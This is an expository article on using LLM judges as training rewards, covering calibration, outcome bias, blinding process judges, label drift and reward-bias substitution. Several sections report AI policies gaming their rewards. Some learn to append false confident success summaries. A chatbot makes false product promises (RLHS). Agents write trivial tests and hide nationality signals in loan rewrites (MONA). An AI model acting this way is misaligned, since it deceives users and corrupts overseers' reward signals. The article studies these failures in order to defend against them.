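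Perfectly calibrated probabilities can still be useless for training. If an agent completes a task 30% of the time and the judge scores every rollout of that task 0.3, the scores are calibrated, but every advantage is zero.

### Good scores, bad choices

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across a whole dataset, but this correlation can be high even when the judge misranks rollouts of the same task. Suppose two rollouts of an easy task have reference scores of 8 and 9, and two rollouts of a hard task have reference scores of 2 and 3. A judge that gives the easy pair 9 and 8 and the hard pair 3 and 2 ranks both pairs backwards, yet its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the reference scores. The correlation is high because the judge scores the easy task's rollouts above the hard task's, but GRPO removes that difference when it subtracts each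 group's mean.

Landesberg measured how much this matters on 5,000 chatbot prompts, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and these scores were compared with quality scores from the dataset, which may not be human ratings. The correlation between the two was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. When GPT-5 picked the best of four answers, it achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

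About three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82, though the judge was no better at telling the original four answers apart. A benchmark full of obvious failures could therefore make a judge look ready for training when it isn't.

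In a follow-up on 500 prompts, all five judges had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. GPT-5.2 captured 69.4% of the possible improvement, while Llama 3.3 70B captured 18.6%. In a pilot that sampled several answers from one model, the closest test to a GRPO group, the judge captured only 2.2% despite an overall correlation of 0.70. This figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts and used GPT-5.2's scores as the reference.

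Landesberg then calibrated the scores of the five judges. Monotone calibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but the share of the improvement captured fell by 0.3 points. The calibrated judges would look better in the usual check but choose no better answers. Adding answer length to the calibration raised the share captured by 2.6 points, but agreement with the reference fell by 3.7 points on pairs where the judge had a preference. Length broke many of the ties, often in favour of the worse answer.

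Asking the judge to compare answers directly helped more than adjusting its scores. On 7,000 pairs of answers, the judge captured 21.1% of the possible improvement when it scored answers separately and 61.2% when it compared them. But in a stricter best-of-four test that counted tokens, comparing all the pairs did worse than scoring answers separately.

### Errors that depend on the trajectory

Suppose a judge passes 90% of successful trajectories, whether or not they end in a confident summary of success. It also wrongly passes 40% of failed trajectories that end in such a summary, but only 10% of other failed trajectories. A policy can exploit this structured error by learning to write the summary.

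If half the trajectories have a summary, and half succeed whether or not they have one, the overall false-pass rate is 25%. A correction based on that rate gives failures an average reward of zero, so it looks right in an audit of the averages. The table shows what each type of trajectory earns under this correction and three alternatives.

| Reward | Failed, no summary | Failed, summary | Succeeded, no summary | Succeeded, summary |
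|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdict | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One correction for all | −0.23 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibrated probability | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Separate corrections | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If every trajectory gets the same correction, a failed one still gets a higher reward when it ends in a summary, and GRPO computes the same advantages for the first two rows. Matching a judge's average score to the true average is therefore a weak safeguard. In controlled training runs, judges whose acceptance rate matched the answer key's still trained policies to refuse.

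The third row uses the probability that a trajectory succeeded, given the verdict and whether there is a summary, as the reward. These scores are calibrated as predictions, and trajectories with and without a summary both receive 0.50 on average. But they create the wrong incentive, because a policy that is failing a task can still double its expected reward by adding a summary, while a successful one loses reward by adding one.

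Correcting trajectories with and without a summary separately, each using its own false-pass rate, removes the incentive to add one. Without a summary, a pass earns 1.125 and a fail −0.125. With a summary, a pass earns 1.20 and a fail −0.80, and the larger penalty cancels the benefit of the extra false passes. Successful trajectories lose nothing on average by including a summary. The cancellation is exact for the rewards, but dividing by the standard deviation in a small GRPO group can leave some distortion.

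Such corrections need many labels. Estimating the 40% false-pass rate to within 10 points takes about 90 failed trajectories that include a summary. Five yes-or-no features define 32 groups, some of which may be rare. Developers also have to know which features matter, just as they must when writing a warning or retraining data.

A regression can use the labels more efficiently by predicting the human label from the judge's score and several features at once. But if agents in the labelled sample wrote summaries more often when they succeeded, the regression may raise the score for the summary itself. The policy can then get a higher score by writing a summary without completing the task. Landesberg's result with length is a small example of an added feature making choices worse.

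### Aligning several judges with people

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a panel of judges. It estimates each judge's position bias, finds what the judges agree on, and then adjusts that consensus to fit a limited number of human comparisons. The method ranks chatbots from comparisons of single answers.

As in the earlier model of swapping, each judge adds a fixed bonus for the first slot, but the quality difference is now the gap between two chatbots' overall scores. Each chatbot has the same score in all its comparisons, so the method can estimate the bonus without needing every pair in both orders. With only 5% of the comparisons in swapped order, its predictions of human preferences stayed stable, while the predictions of a method that ignored order got much worse. Correcting position bias could therefore require fewer swapped comparisons, provided each judge's bonus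 is roughly constant.

The simplest version uses human comparisons to estimate a single number, which multiplies the judges' consensus scores. Ranking 20 chatbots from human comparisons alone means estimating 19 numbers. In theory, that makes the excess prediction error 19 times as large for the same number of labels, if people agree with the consensus. But multiplying every score by the same positive number can't change the ranking, so if the judges collectively rank the wrong chatbot higher, this version will too.

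An adaptive version lets the human comparisons change the consensus itself. It looks for the scores that minimise

error on human comparisons + λ × error on judges' comparisons

The method chooses λ by estimating how well each value would predict a held-out human comparison. A larger λ gives the judges more influence, which helps when human labels are scarce and the judges are good, while a small λ lets the human labels override the judges.

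The researchers collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks. The largest benchmark, based on Chatbot Arena, had 20 chatbots and 5,430 human comparisons with a clear winner. DIAL ranked the chatbots well with fewer than 800 human comparisons, while a ranking from human comparisons alone needed 800 to give usable scores in every random split of the data. From 800 comparisons upwards, DIAL's adaptive version had little or no advantage over a simpler method that applied monotone calibration to the consensus. When the researchers kept only 2,000 of the judges' verdicts, the adaptive version improved as they added human labels, but the simplest version barely did.

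The overall consensus also failed to match human preferences on the 828 records that were not in English. A statistical test rejected the match in every split where the researchers could run it. They then refitted the consensus to those records, as a separate correction for the language of the prompt. This improved the predictions of human preferences, and the test never rejected the refitted consensus.

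DIAL can't score a new rollout directly because it learns scores only for the chatbots in its comparisons. Developers might reuse its estimates of position bias in a GRPO group, but Cai and colleagues do not test this or train a policy. Landesberg leaves repeated optimisation against the judge to later work. Reward models trained on human preferences come closest to a human-calibrated reward, but the policies in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments still exploited them.

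### When the labels are biased

Calibration passes the labellers' biases on to the judge. For example, matching judges to the annotators in Mikhailov and colleagues' comparison would remove the judges' excess preference for length but keep any preference for length that the annotators had. Labellers who rate an agent's decisions when they know the result may also show the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found.

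Human labels can understate the judge's error when people and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose people wrongly accept 20% of failed trajectories that end in a confident summary, and the judge passes all of those too. Those trajectories are labelled as successes, so the judge's measured false-pass rate for failures with a summary is 25% instead of the true 40%. Even if scores for trajectories with and without a summary are corrected separately, a failed trajectory with a summary then receives an average reward of about 0.2 instead of zero.

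Blinding helps when developers can hide the biasing information without hiding what labellers need to do the work. They can hide which model produced a trajectory, what the judge decided and, when labellers rate individual decisions, how the task ended, but they can't hide the length of an answer from someone who has to read it. To label task success, labellers can check the final state instead of relying on the agent's account. For example, they can open the order page to see whether the delivery address changed.

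Expert labellers may be harder to fool, but they cost more. Developers can have experts check a random sample of a larger set of cheap labels, then add the average gap between the expert and cheap labels to the cheap labels' overall average, as in prediction-powered inference. *BayesJudge* instead estimates a table of error rates for each rater, such as how often the rater calls a tie when the first answer is better. On pairs of summaries, it distinguished the three experts from the five crowdworkers without data on which raters were experts. However, it assumes that a rater's error rates don't depend on the content, so it can't represent a rater who is usually careful but trusts confident summaries.

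### When the labels go stale

A judge's error rates can also change when a different model writes the outputs. Fiedler measured this with Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. On biology questions from an exam benchmark, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when judging answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when judging those from Qwen 2.5 7B. The sensitivity and specificity correction divides by J, so when J is 0.09, it multiplies any error in the observed rate by about 11.

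Using the same correction for both models can therefore seriously distort the comparison. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected estimate ranked the better model as worse, with high confidence. In simulations where J was low and differed greatly between the models, the shared correction gave worse estimates than the raw verdicts.

Early and late versions of one policy could differ in the same way as two models. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 40% while the share of its failures that end in a confident summary rises from 10% to 90%. With the false-pass rates used above, the judge's overall false-pass rate rises from 13% to 37%. With a correction based on the old labels, the estimated success rate would rise from 40% to 59%, although the agent had only learned to write confident summaries.

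Developers can catch this by having people label fresh rollouts during training. In the example, comparing 50 failures from early in training with 50 from late in training would usually reveal the change. Collecting 50 failures takes about 85 randomly chosen rollouts each time. A sample of that size would miss a trick that appears in 2% of rollouts about 18% of the time, so it makes sense to also label some of the most highly rewarded rollouts. These extra rollouts should stay out of the estimate of the average because they are not a random sample.

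It is unclear how often developers should relabel, because Fiedler compared fixed models, not successive versions of one policy. New labels don't change what the policy learns under GRPO if developers only use them to update one correction for all trajectories. To change that, developers have to add a separate correction for the newly found feature or retrain the judge on the false passes. They can also use the labels to decide when to stop training, before the gap between the reward and the true success rate grows further.

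## Hiding outcomes from judges of an agent's steps

Developers can hide an agent's results from a process judge, just as they can from people who label its decisions. A process judge that is shown that the task succeeded may rate a careless step as careful, much as Baron and Hershey's students did with the physician's decision. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* lists a related bias called fallacy oversight, in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct. Hiding the result prevents the judge from using it, while a warning may not.

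### What to hide

A sensible starting rule is to show the judge what the agent had when it acted, and nothing else.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | When judging one step |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps and their tool outputs | What the agent knew | Show |
| The step's own tool output and all later steps | How the action turned out | Hide |
| The agent's final message | The result the agent claims | Hide |
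| A test result or success verdict | The result | Hide |
| A reference solution | Facts the agent may not have had | Depends on the task |
| Other reviewers' opinions | Their conclusion | Hide |

Removing the final verdict hides much less of the outcome than cutting the trajectory at the step being judged. Suppose an agent deletes a directory at step 6 without looking inside, and at step 9 a script crashes because its dataset is missing. If developers remove only the words "task failed" from the end of the record, the judge can still read about the crash. To hide the result, they have to end the record right after the agent's command at step 6, before the tool's response.

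Cutting off the trajectory after the step being judged takes more computation because each step needs its own call. For a 50-step trajectory, the judge reads one step in the first call, two in the second and so on, for a total of 1,275 steps of text instead of the 50 it would read in a single call. Developers can avoid much of the extra computation by storing and reusing the model's computations for the shared beginning, or by judging only a few important steps.

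The cut can also hide legitimate evidence, such as a failing test, so a blinded judge may give a faulty edit a high score.

### An experiment with four kinds of evidence

In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how a judge's scores change with what it sees. They used three small Qwen3 models as agents on 158 tasks from seven Python code repositories. In each task, the agent received buggy code and a description of the bug, and had up to 14 actions to write a regression test, which should fail while the bug is present and pass once it is fixed. The agent could run its draft tests on the buggy code but never saw the fix.

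The experiment produced 1,255 trajectories, each with two results. The visible result came from running the submitted test once on the buggy code, where it should fail. The sealed result also used the real fix, which the agent never saw and the judge saw in only one condition. To meet the sealed standard, a test had to fail before the fix and pass after it, do the same when repeated, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Of the 722 tests that failed on the buggy code, only 208 met this standard. The other 514 failed for reasons the fix did not address. None of the tests that passed on the buggy code met the standard.

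The main judge, Qwen3-32B, rated each trajectory from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as whether the agent had reproduced the bug and whether its test was specific to that bug. Yan and colleagues averaged the five ratings and measured how well the average separated trajectories that met the sealed standard from those that didn't.

The measure was AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting a tie as half. For example, suppose two successes score 4.2 and 3.0, and three failures score 3.6, 2.8 and 2.0. The success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

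The judge scored the same trajectories under four conditions:

| What the judge saw | AUC | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The trajectory | 0.728 | |
| The trajectory and the real fix | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to +0.043) |
| The trajectory and the visible result | 0.831 | +0.103 (+0.061 to +0.149) |
| The trajectory without tool outputs | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to +0.050) |

Only the visible result made a clear difference. It also raised the AUC by 0.071 for a 14-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring. Showing the reference solution had no clear effect, although Yan and colleagues had expected it to be the most serious leak. Removing tool outputs also made no clear difference for the 32B judge, but it lowered the AUC of an ordinary 14B judge by 0.047. The 32B judge may have relied on the agent's account of its work, which was still in the record.

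The judge in the first row was only partly blinded. It still saw the output of the agent's own tests, which often revealed the visible result. The experiment therefore measures the effect of stating a verdict, and hiding every trace of the result could have a larger effect.

### Why the unblinded judge looks better

A developer who picked the judge with the highest AUC would choose the one that saw the visible result, even though much of its advantage comes from information the developer already has. On these counts, a rule that ignored the trajectories and scored every test that failed on the buggy code as 1 and everything else as 0 would have an AUC of about 0.75, higher than the blinded judge's.

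Yan and colleagues therefore tested how much each judge adds to what the visible result and the tokens, time and turns used already predict. A statistical model using only that information had an AUC of 0.826 on repositories it had not been trained on. Adding the blinded 32B judge's score raised the AUC by 0.050, to 0.876, while adding the unblinded judge's score instead raised it by 0.056. The unblinded judge's lead of 0.103 thus shrinks to about 0.006 once the comparison accounts for the visible result and the resources used.

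Four smaller blinded judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, added at most 0.023, which could be due to chance. Letting the 14-billion-parameter judge reason first improved its AUC but did not increase what it added. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model added 0.049, so the result for the larger judge does not depend on one model family.

Yan and colleagues conclude that simple counts could replace most of the larger judge's contribution, but their figures do not show this. They counted eight easily logged features of each trajectory, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran tests. With these counts in the statistical model, the judge added only 0.020 to the AUC. But the counts alone raised the AUC only from 0.826 to 0.827. The judge's contribution shrank because the model that included the judge did worse with the counts (0.847) than without them (0.876). The extra features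 seem more likely to have made predictions worse on new repositories than to have captured the information the judge provided.

Using the blinded score to help choose the best of several attempts at one task, the test most relevant to GRPO, improved the result by only 0.006. Most groups probably contained no success to choose, since just 16.6% of trajectories met the sealed standard and 91% of those came from two repositories. A cleaner comparison used 46 pairs of attempts by the same agent at the same task that had the same visible result but different sealed results. The judge scored the better attempt higher in 26 pairs, lower in 9, and the same as the other attempt in 11. This suggests the judge has some ability to compare rollouts of one task, but the sample is small.

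When the judge saw only the first four of the 14 actions, its score still improved predictions by 0.061 over those based on the other information from the same actions. A judge can therefore have enough to assess even when a trajectory is cut short. Yan and colleagues did not train a policy with any of these scores.

### What outcome bias does to the reward

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. One succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, and these chances are also what the actions deserve as quality scores, 0.7 and 0.3. A blinded judge gives exactly those scores. An outcome-biased judge bases half of its score on quality and half on the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure:

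| Action | Score after success | Score after failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 70% of the time | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Succeeds 30% of the time | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The average scores from a judge that sees outcomes equal the blinded judge's scores. Over many rollouts, good and bad luck cancel out, so the policy learns to prefer the better action under either judge.

Averaging doesn't help when an action's success rate doesn't match its quality. Suppose a third action skips a required safety check and succeeds 90% of the time, but deserves only 0.6 because of the risk. The biased judge gives it 0.75 on average, more than the 0.70 it gives the careful action. In effect, the bias adds a reward for success, which here is large enough to teach the policy to skip the check. If developers already reward task completion separately, the policy is rewarded twice for the same result.

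With few rollouts, luck also affects the scores. If the policy tries the first two actions once each, there is a 9% chance that the worse one succeeds and the better one fails. The worse one then gets the higher score, an error a blinded judge would never make with these two actions.

If all eight rollouts in a GRPO group take the same action, which succeeds 70% of the time, a judge that can't see outcomes gives them all the same score, so their advantages are zero. But 94% of such groups contain both successes and failures. A judge biased by seeing outcomes scores the successes higher, and the resulting full-sized advantages reflect only luck.

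Those advantages add up to zero, so they mostly cancel for the action that all eight rollouts share, but not for incidental steps. If three of the eight rollouts also opened an irrelevant help page, all three succeed in about a third of groups. In those groups, the update encourages the policy to open help pages unless the other five rollouts also succeed. An ordinary reward for success creates the same noise. Developers often add a process judge to reduce it, but an outcome-biased judge brings some of it back.

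### Hiding the steps instead of the outcome

A judge that sees only the final reply can miss mistakes in the agent's earlier steps. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures this with a simulated customer-support desk. The simulated agent is a fixed script that follows a written procedure; for example, it checks that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. Mohammadi inserted one mistake at a time into correct runs and replayed them. The resulting dataset has 300 faulty trajectories and 100 clean ones, with known labels.

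Four of the six kinds of mistake left the final reply unchanged. For example, the agent could skip the eligibility check and still issue the correct refund. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with each of these four mistakes, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Its paired discrimination, the flag rate on faulty runs minus the rate on the clean runs they came from, was therefore zero.

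When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 runs with these mistakes and none of the 100 clean runs. Both the steps and the instructions mattered. When the model saw every step but was asked to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination was 0.69. It still caught every refund made without the check or for the wrong amount, but only six of 50 cases where the agent used the wrong tool. When it was told to check each step but saw only the reply, it again could not tell faulty runs from clean ones.

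In training, a judge that sees only the reply would give the same expected reward to an agent that checks eligibility and one that doesn't. GRPO would then not reinforce the check, and even a small penalty for extra steps could train the agent to skip it.

But developers can't safely ignore the reply either. In 50 trajectories, the only mistake was an invented promise at the end, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge that checked every step caught one wording, a promised voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three wordings only once in the 42 trajectories that used them. Developers could reasonably use one judge for the steps and another to compare the reply with the evidence, though Mohammadi did not test this.

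The perfect score on the four hidden mistakes may also be a product of the simulation. When the 14B model ran the support desk for 60 episodes, a rule-based checker flagged 13, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked each step caught only six of these and flagged four of the 47 episodes that the checker passed. The judge that saw only the reply caught 11 but also flagged 18 of the 47.

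### Keeping earlier verdicts out of the prompt

An earlier reviewer's opinion can influence a judge even when the judge can examine the result itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.99. The researchers then added a false note that a domain expert had judged the run a failure. The judge again confirmed the 200 records, but deferred to the expert and failed the run with a stated confidence of 0.70.

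Across four judges and five sets of agent tasks, notes claiming that the agent had succeeded or failed led judges to reverse up to 40% of the verdicts they had originally got right. Judges reversed about one in ten even when the note was a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the trajectory. Notes claiming failure usually led to more of these reversals than notes claiming success.

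Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more likely to change a correct verdict on runs where they took more turns, although the two open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern. In most of the Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge had written the right conclusion and then overruled it to agree with the note.

Earlier scores can bias a judge in a similar way. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that a judge's score from one call often remains in the prompt for the next. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect in the paper's test of one model on one numerical task. Developers who judge steps one at a time can avoid this by leaving earlier scores out of each new call.

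Brown and colleagues argue against simply hiding other opinions, because a contradicting note sometimes corrects a mistake. Such notes overturned 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its wrong ones. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews reduced these rates to 5% and 12%. Only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation, so many were right by luck.

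These rates allow a rough comparison between showing and hiding the notes. Suppose a note contradicts the judge, and the judge is right with probability a. Showing the note does more good than harm only if 0.30 × (1 − a) is greater than 0.18 × a, which means the judge must be wrong in more than 37.5% of such disagreements. With the added instruction, this threshold falls to about 29%.

When computing a reward, developers can still use the other reviewer's verdict without showing it to the judge. They can combine it with the judge's score afterwards, as they would in a panel. This lets them decide how much weight the verdict gets, and the reviewer's confident tone can't sway the judge.

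### When seeing the outcome improves judgement

Hiding outcomes can be the wrong choice when the policy can mislead the judge about them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that advise shoppers. Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and none is available. A chatbot that falsely promises one may get a high rating at the end of the conversation, because the customer hasn't yet found out. Training on that rating teaches the chatbot to make false promises.

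In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates the customer's purchase and what the customer then discovers about the product. The evaluator sees this simulated result before rating the chatbot. The simulation takes the product's features from a hidden table, not from the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated product by lying about it.

Llama 3.1 70B served as the customer, evaluator and simulator during training. When a smaller Llama model was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the real value of its advice fell below zero, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight ratings, both rose.

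Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. Utility was −1 for a purchase that did not meet the customer's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
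| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A judge that saw only the conversation would also have had difficulty telling the chatbots apart.

This is strong evidence for showing consequences in that setting, but luck played little part in it. The chatbot already had the correct information about whether the television had 8K resolution, so the result exposed a false claim. In Baron and Hershey's experiment, by contrast, the patient's death was bad luck. The chatbot experiments also concern short advisory conversations, not agents that take many actions with tools.

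### Rewarding foresight

Outcomes are a less trustworthy guide when the agent can influence how developers measure them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose rewarding each step for how useful an overseer expects it to be, without showing the overseer what happened next. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The overseer considers a step's likely future effects, but the training algorithm considers only the current step's reward.

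In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a step includes the rewards that follow it:

ordinary credit for step t = reward at t + rewards at all later steps

MONA credit for step t = immediate reward at t + overseer's approval at t

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns a reward for passing those tests. A judge gives the tests 0.9 for correctness whether they are thorough or trivial. The program earns 0.5 with thorough tests and 1 with trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the sum of both rewards, which is 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits that step with only the judge's 0.9 in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by writing tests that are easier to pass.

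Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. A language model judged the agent's tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but overly simple tests. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, even though both methods used the same judge.

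A second experiment compares foresight with outcomes more directly. An agent first rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to hide clues to nationality in its rewrite. For example, when two applications differed only in nationality, it described the English applicant's finances more negatively than the Welsh applicant's. Under MONA, where a language model rated the rewritten application, the decisions did not depend on nationality.

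The researchers then replaced the language model's approval with a reward based on the outcome. A frozen model read the rewritten application and made a loan decision, and the first step's reward depended on whether that decision was correct. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. MONA still limited credit to the current step, but that step's reward now depended on its consequences. Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly testing the effect of hiding outcomes from a judge during training, though its task has only two steps.

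To get MONA's protection, developers have to hide the outcome from the process judge and also compute a separate advantage for each step. If they instead add up the blinded judge's step scores and give every step the total, as basic GRPO does, an early step is still rewarded for raising later steps' scores.

MONA can't prevent a trick that works in a single step, such as flattering the evaluator or writing a program that returns the answers the tests expect. It also keeps the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. In early 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

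### Choosing between hindsight and foresight

In response to *RLHS*, Farquhar and colleagues argue that misleading a customer is a single-step problem. They prefer to solve it with better oversight because feedback based on outcomes invites tricks that take several steps. Their loan experiment supports that concern, but it depended on an outcome measure that rewarded the wrong thing. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues measured the outcome they wanted, which was whether the customer got a suitable product at a good price.

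Showing the judge the outcome is suitable when it reveals something the agent knew and the judge could not check, and when the agent can't tamper with the measurement. For example, if an agent books a flight on the wrong date, the confirmation shows an error the agent could have avoided. If chance also affects the outcome, developers can simulate several outcomes and show the judge all of them, so that one lucky run counts for less.

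Hiding outcomes works better when the judge is assessing how carefully an agent handles risk. For example, backing up a database before changing it matters even when nothing goes wrong, and the judge can assess this from the steps before the change. Hiding outcomes also makes sense when a separate test already rewards success. If the agent can influence the tests, records or summaries that later determine its reward, developers have a reason to also credit each step separately, as MONA does.

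Many agents need to be judged on both their outcomes and their steps. One judge can decide from the final state whether the task succeeded, while another rates selected steps without seeing what followed. Separate scores let developers choose how much each one counts and make it easier to notice when the success rate is rising but step quality is falling.

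## Why a correction can pass a benchmark and fail in training

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of outputs. A policy trained on the corrected reward writes different outputs, and the correction may not work on those. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) analyses this gap for reward models that score single answers. It argues that removing one bias can push a policy towards another, and proves that no score computed only on the benchmark can rule this out.

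### A correction fitted to the wrong answers

Suppose a reward model adds one point for every 100 words, up to a maximum of three points. On a benchmark of answers between 100 and 300 words, developers measure this bonus correctly and subtract one point per 100 words. The corrected reward then shows no preference for length on the benchmark. But if the policy writes answers of 400 to 600 words during training, they all get the same three-point bonus, while the correction still subtracts more from longer answers. A 600-word answer therefore scores two points less than an equally good 400-word one.

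Lamparth and colleagues describe corrections of this kind with a regression. Developers list some features of an answer, such as length and confidence, and find the weights that best predict the reward on the benchmark. They then subtract the part that comes from the unwanted feature:

corrected reward = reward − (weight of the feature on the benchmark) × feature

This correction sets the targeted feature's weight on the benchmark to exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so it will always pass a check for the targeted bias on the same benchmark. The feature's weight can still be far from zero on the policy's own outputs, as it is for the long answers in the example.

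### How removing one bias can feed another

Even when the estimated weight is right everywhere, a correction can have side effects if features are correlated. Suppose a policy's longer answers tend to sound less confident because it writes more when it hedges. Length and confidence are measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average, and their correlation is −0.6. The reward model gives 1 point per standard deviation of length and 0.5 points per standard deviation of confidence.

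Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) multiplied by a number called the KL weight. The ideal policy for this objective has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / KL weight)

If length and confidence follow a normal distribution under the starting policy, this formula shifts their averages by the covariance matrix times the reward weights, divided by the KL weight. Both variances are 1 here, so the covariance is −0.6. With a KL weight of 1, the shifts are:

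length: 1 × 1 + (−0.6) × 0.5 = 0.7

confidence: (−0.6) × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = −0.1

Now developers remove the length bonus completely:

length: 1 × 0 + (−0.6) × 0.5 = −0.3

confidence: (−0.6) × 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The reward for confidence is the same before and after the correction. Before the correction, the pressure towards long answers also pushed the policy towards hedging, which more than cancelled the reward for confidence. Without that pressure, the policy becomes more confident. A developer who tracked only length would see it fall and conclude that the correction had worked.

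A smaller correction has the same problem. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.3 would leave the average length unchanged, but confidence would still rise by 0.32. Removing the length and confidence weights would stop both shifts, but developers could do this only if they knew about both biases.

The direction of the side effect depends on the starting policy. If length and confidence had a correlation of +0.6 in its answers, training would raise confidence by 1.1 with the uncorrected reward model and by only 0.5 with the corrected one. The same correction would then reduce both biases.

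GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group can also amplify the biases that remain after a correction. Suppose three equally good rollouts get length bonuses of 0, 1 and 2, and confidence bonuses of 0.2, 0 and 0.1. Their advantages are −1.16, −0.13 and 1.28, determined almost entirely by length. If developers remove the length bonus, the rewards become 0.2, 0 and 0.1, and the advantages become 1.22, −1.22 and 0. The confidence bonus, which barely mattered before, now determines the whole update. This can happen even if length and confidence are unrelated in the policy's answers.

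### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction's effect by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward (what developers actually want) went up or down, and whether the average of any other unwanted feature changed.

| True reward | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
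|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature carried useful information, as length sometimes does. A weaker correction can fix only the first problem.

The definition of substitution includes any change in another unwanted feature, even a decrease. A correction that made the policy's responses less overconfident as well as shorter would therefore count as having side effects. Developers need to check whether the feature increased or decreased before deciding whether the change is a problem.

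The result can also depend on which benchmark developers used to fit the correction. In one of the paper's simulations, the length bonus follows a curve, and its estimated weight is 1.0 on one benchmark and −1.4 on another where answers are shorter on average. The correction fitted to the second benchmark adds a reward for length, which raises the true reward, while the correction fitted to the first lowers it.

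### What a benchmark score cannot show

In their impossibility theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that cases with all the same benchmark scores can lead to four different training outcomes: success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. The theorem covers every score that depends only on the benchmark outputs, their features, and their original, corrected and even true rewards. Adding more examples or features to the benchmark doesn't remove this limit.

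Only the starting policy varies in the proof. The reward is the unweighted sum of length, confidence and quality, and the true reward is quality alone. On the benchmark, the three features are uncorrelated. The correction removes length, and the four starting policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. The table follows the proof's construction with a KL weight of 1, but reverses the sign of the correlation between length and confidence so that confidence rises.

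| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

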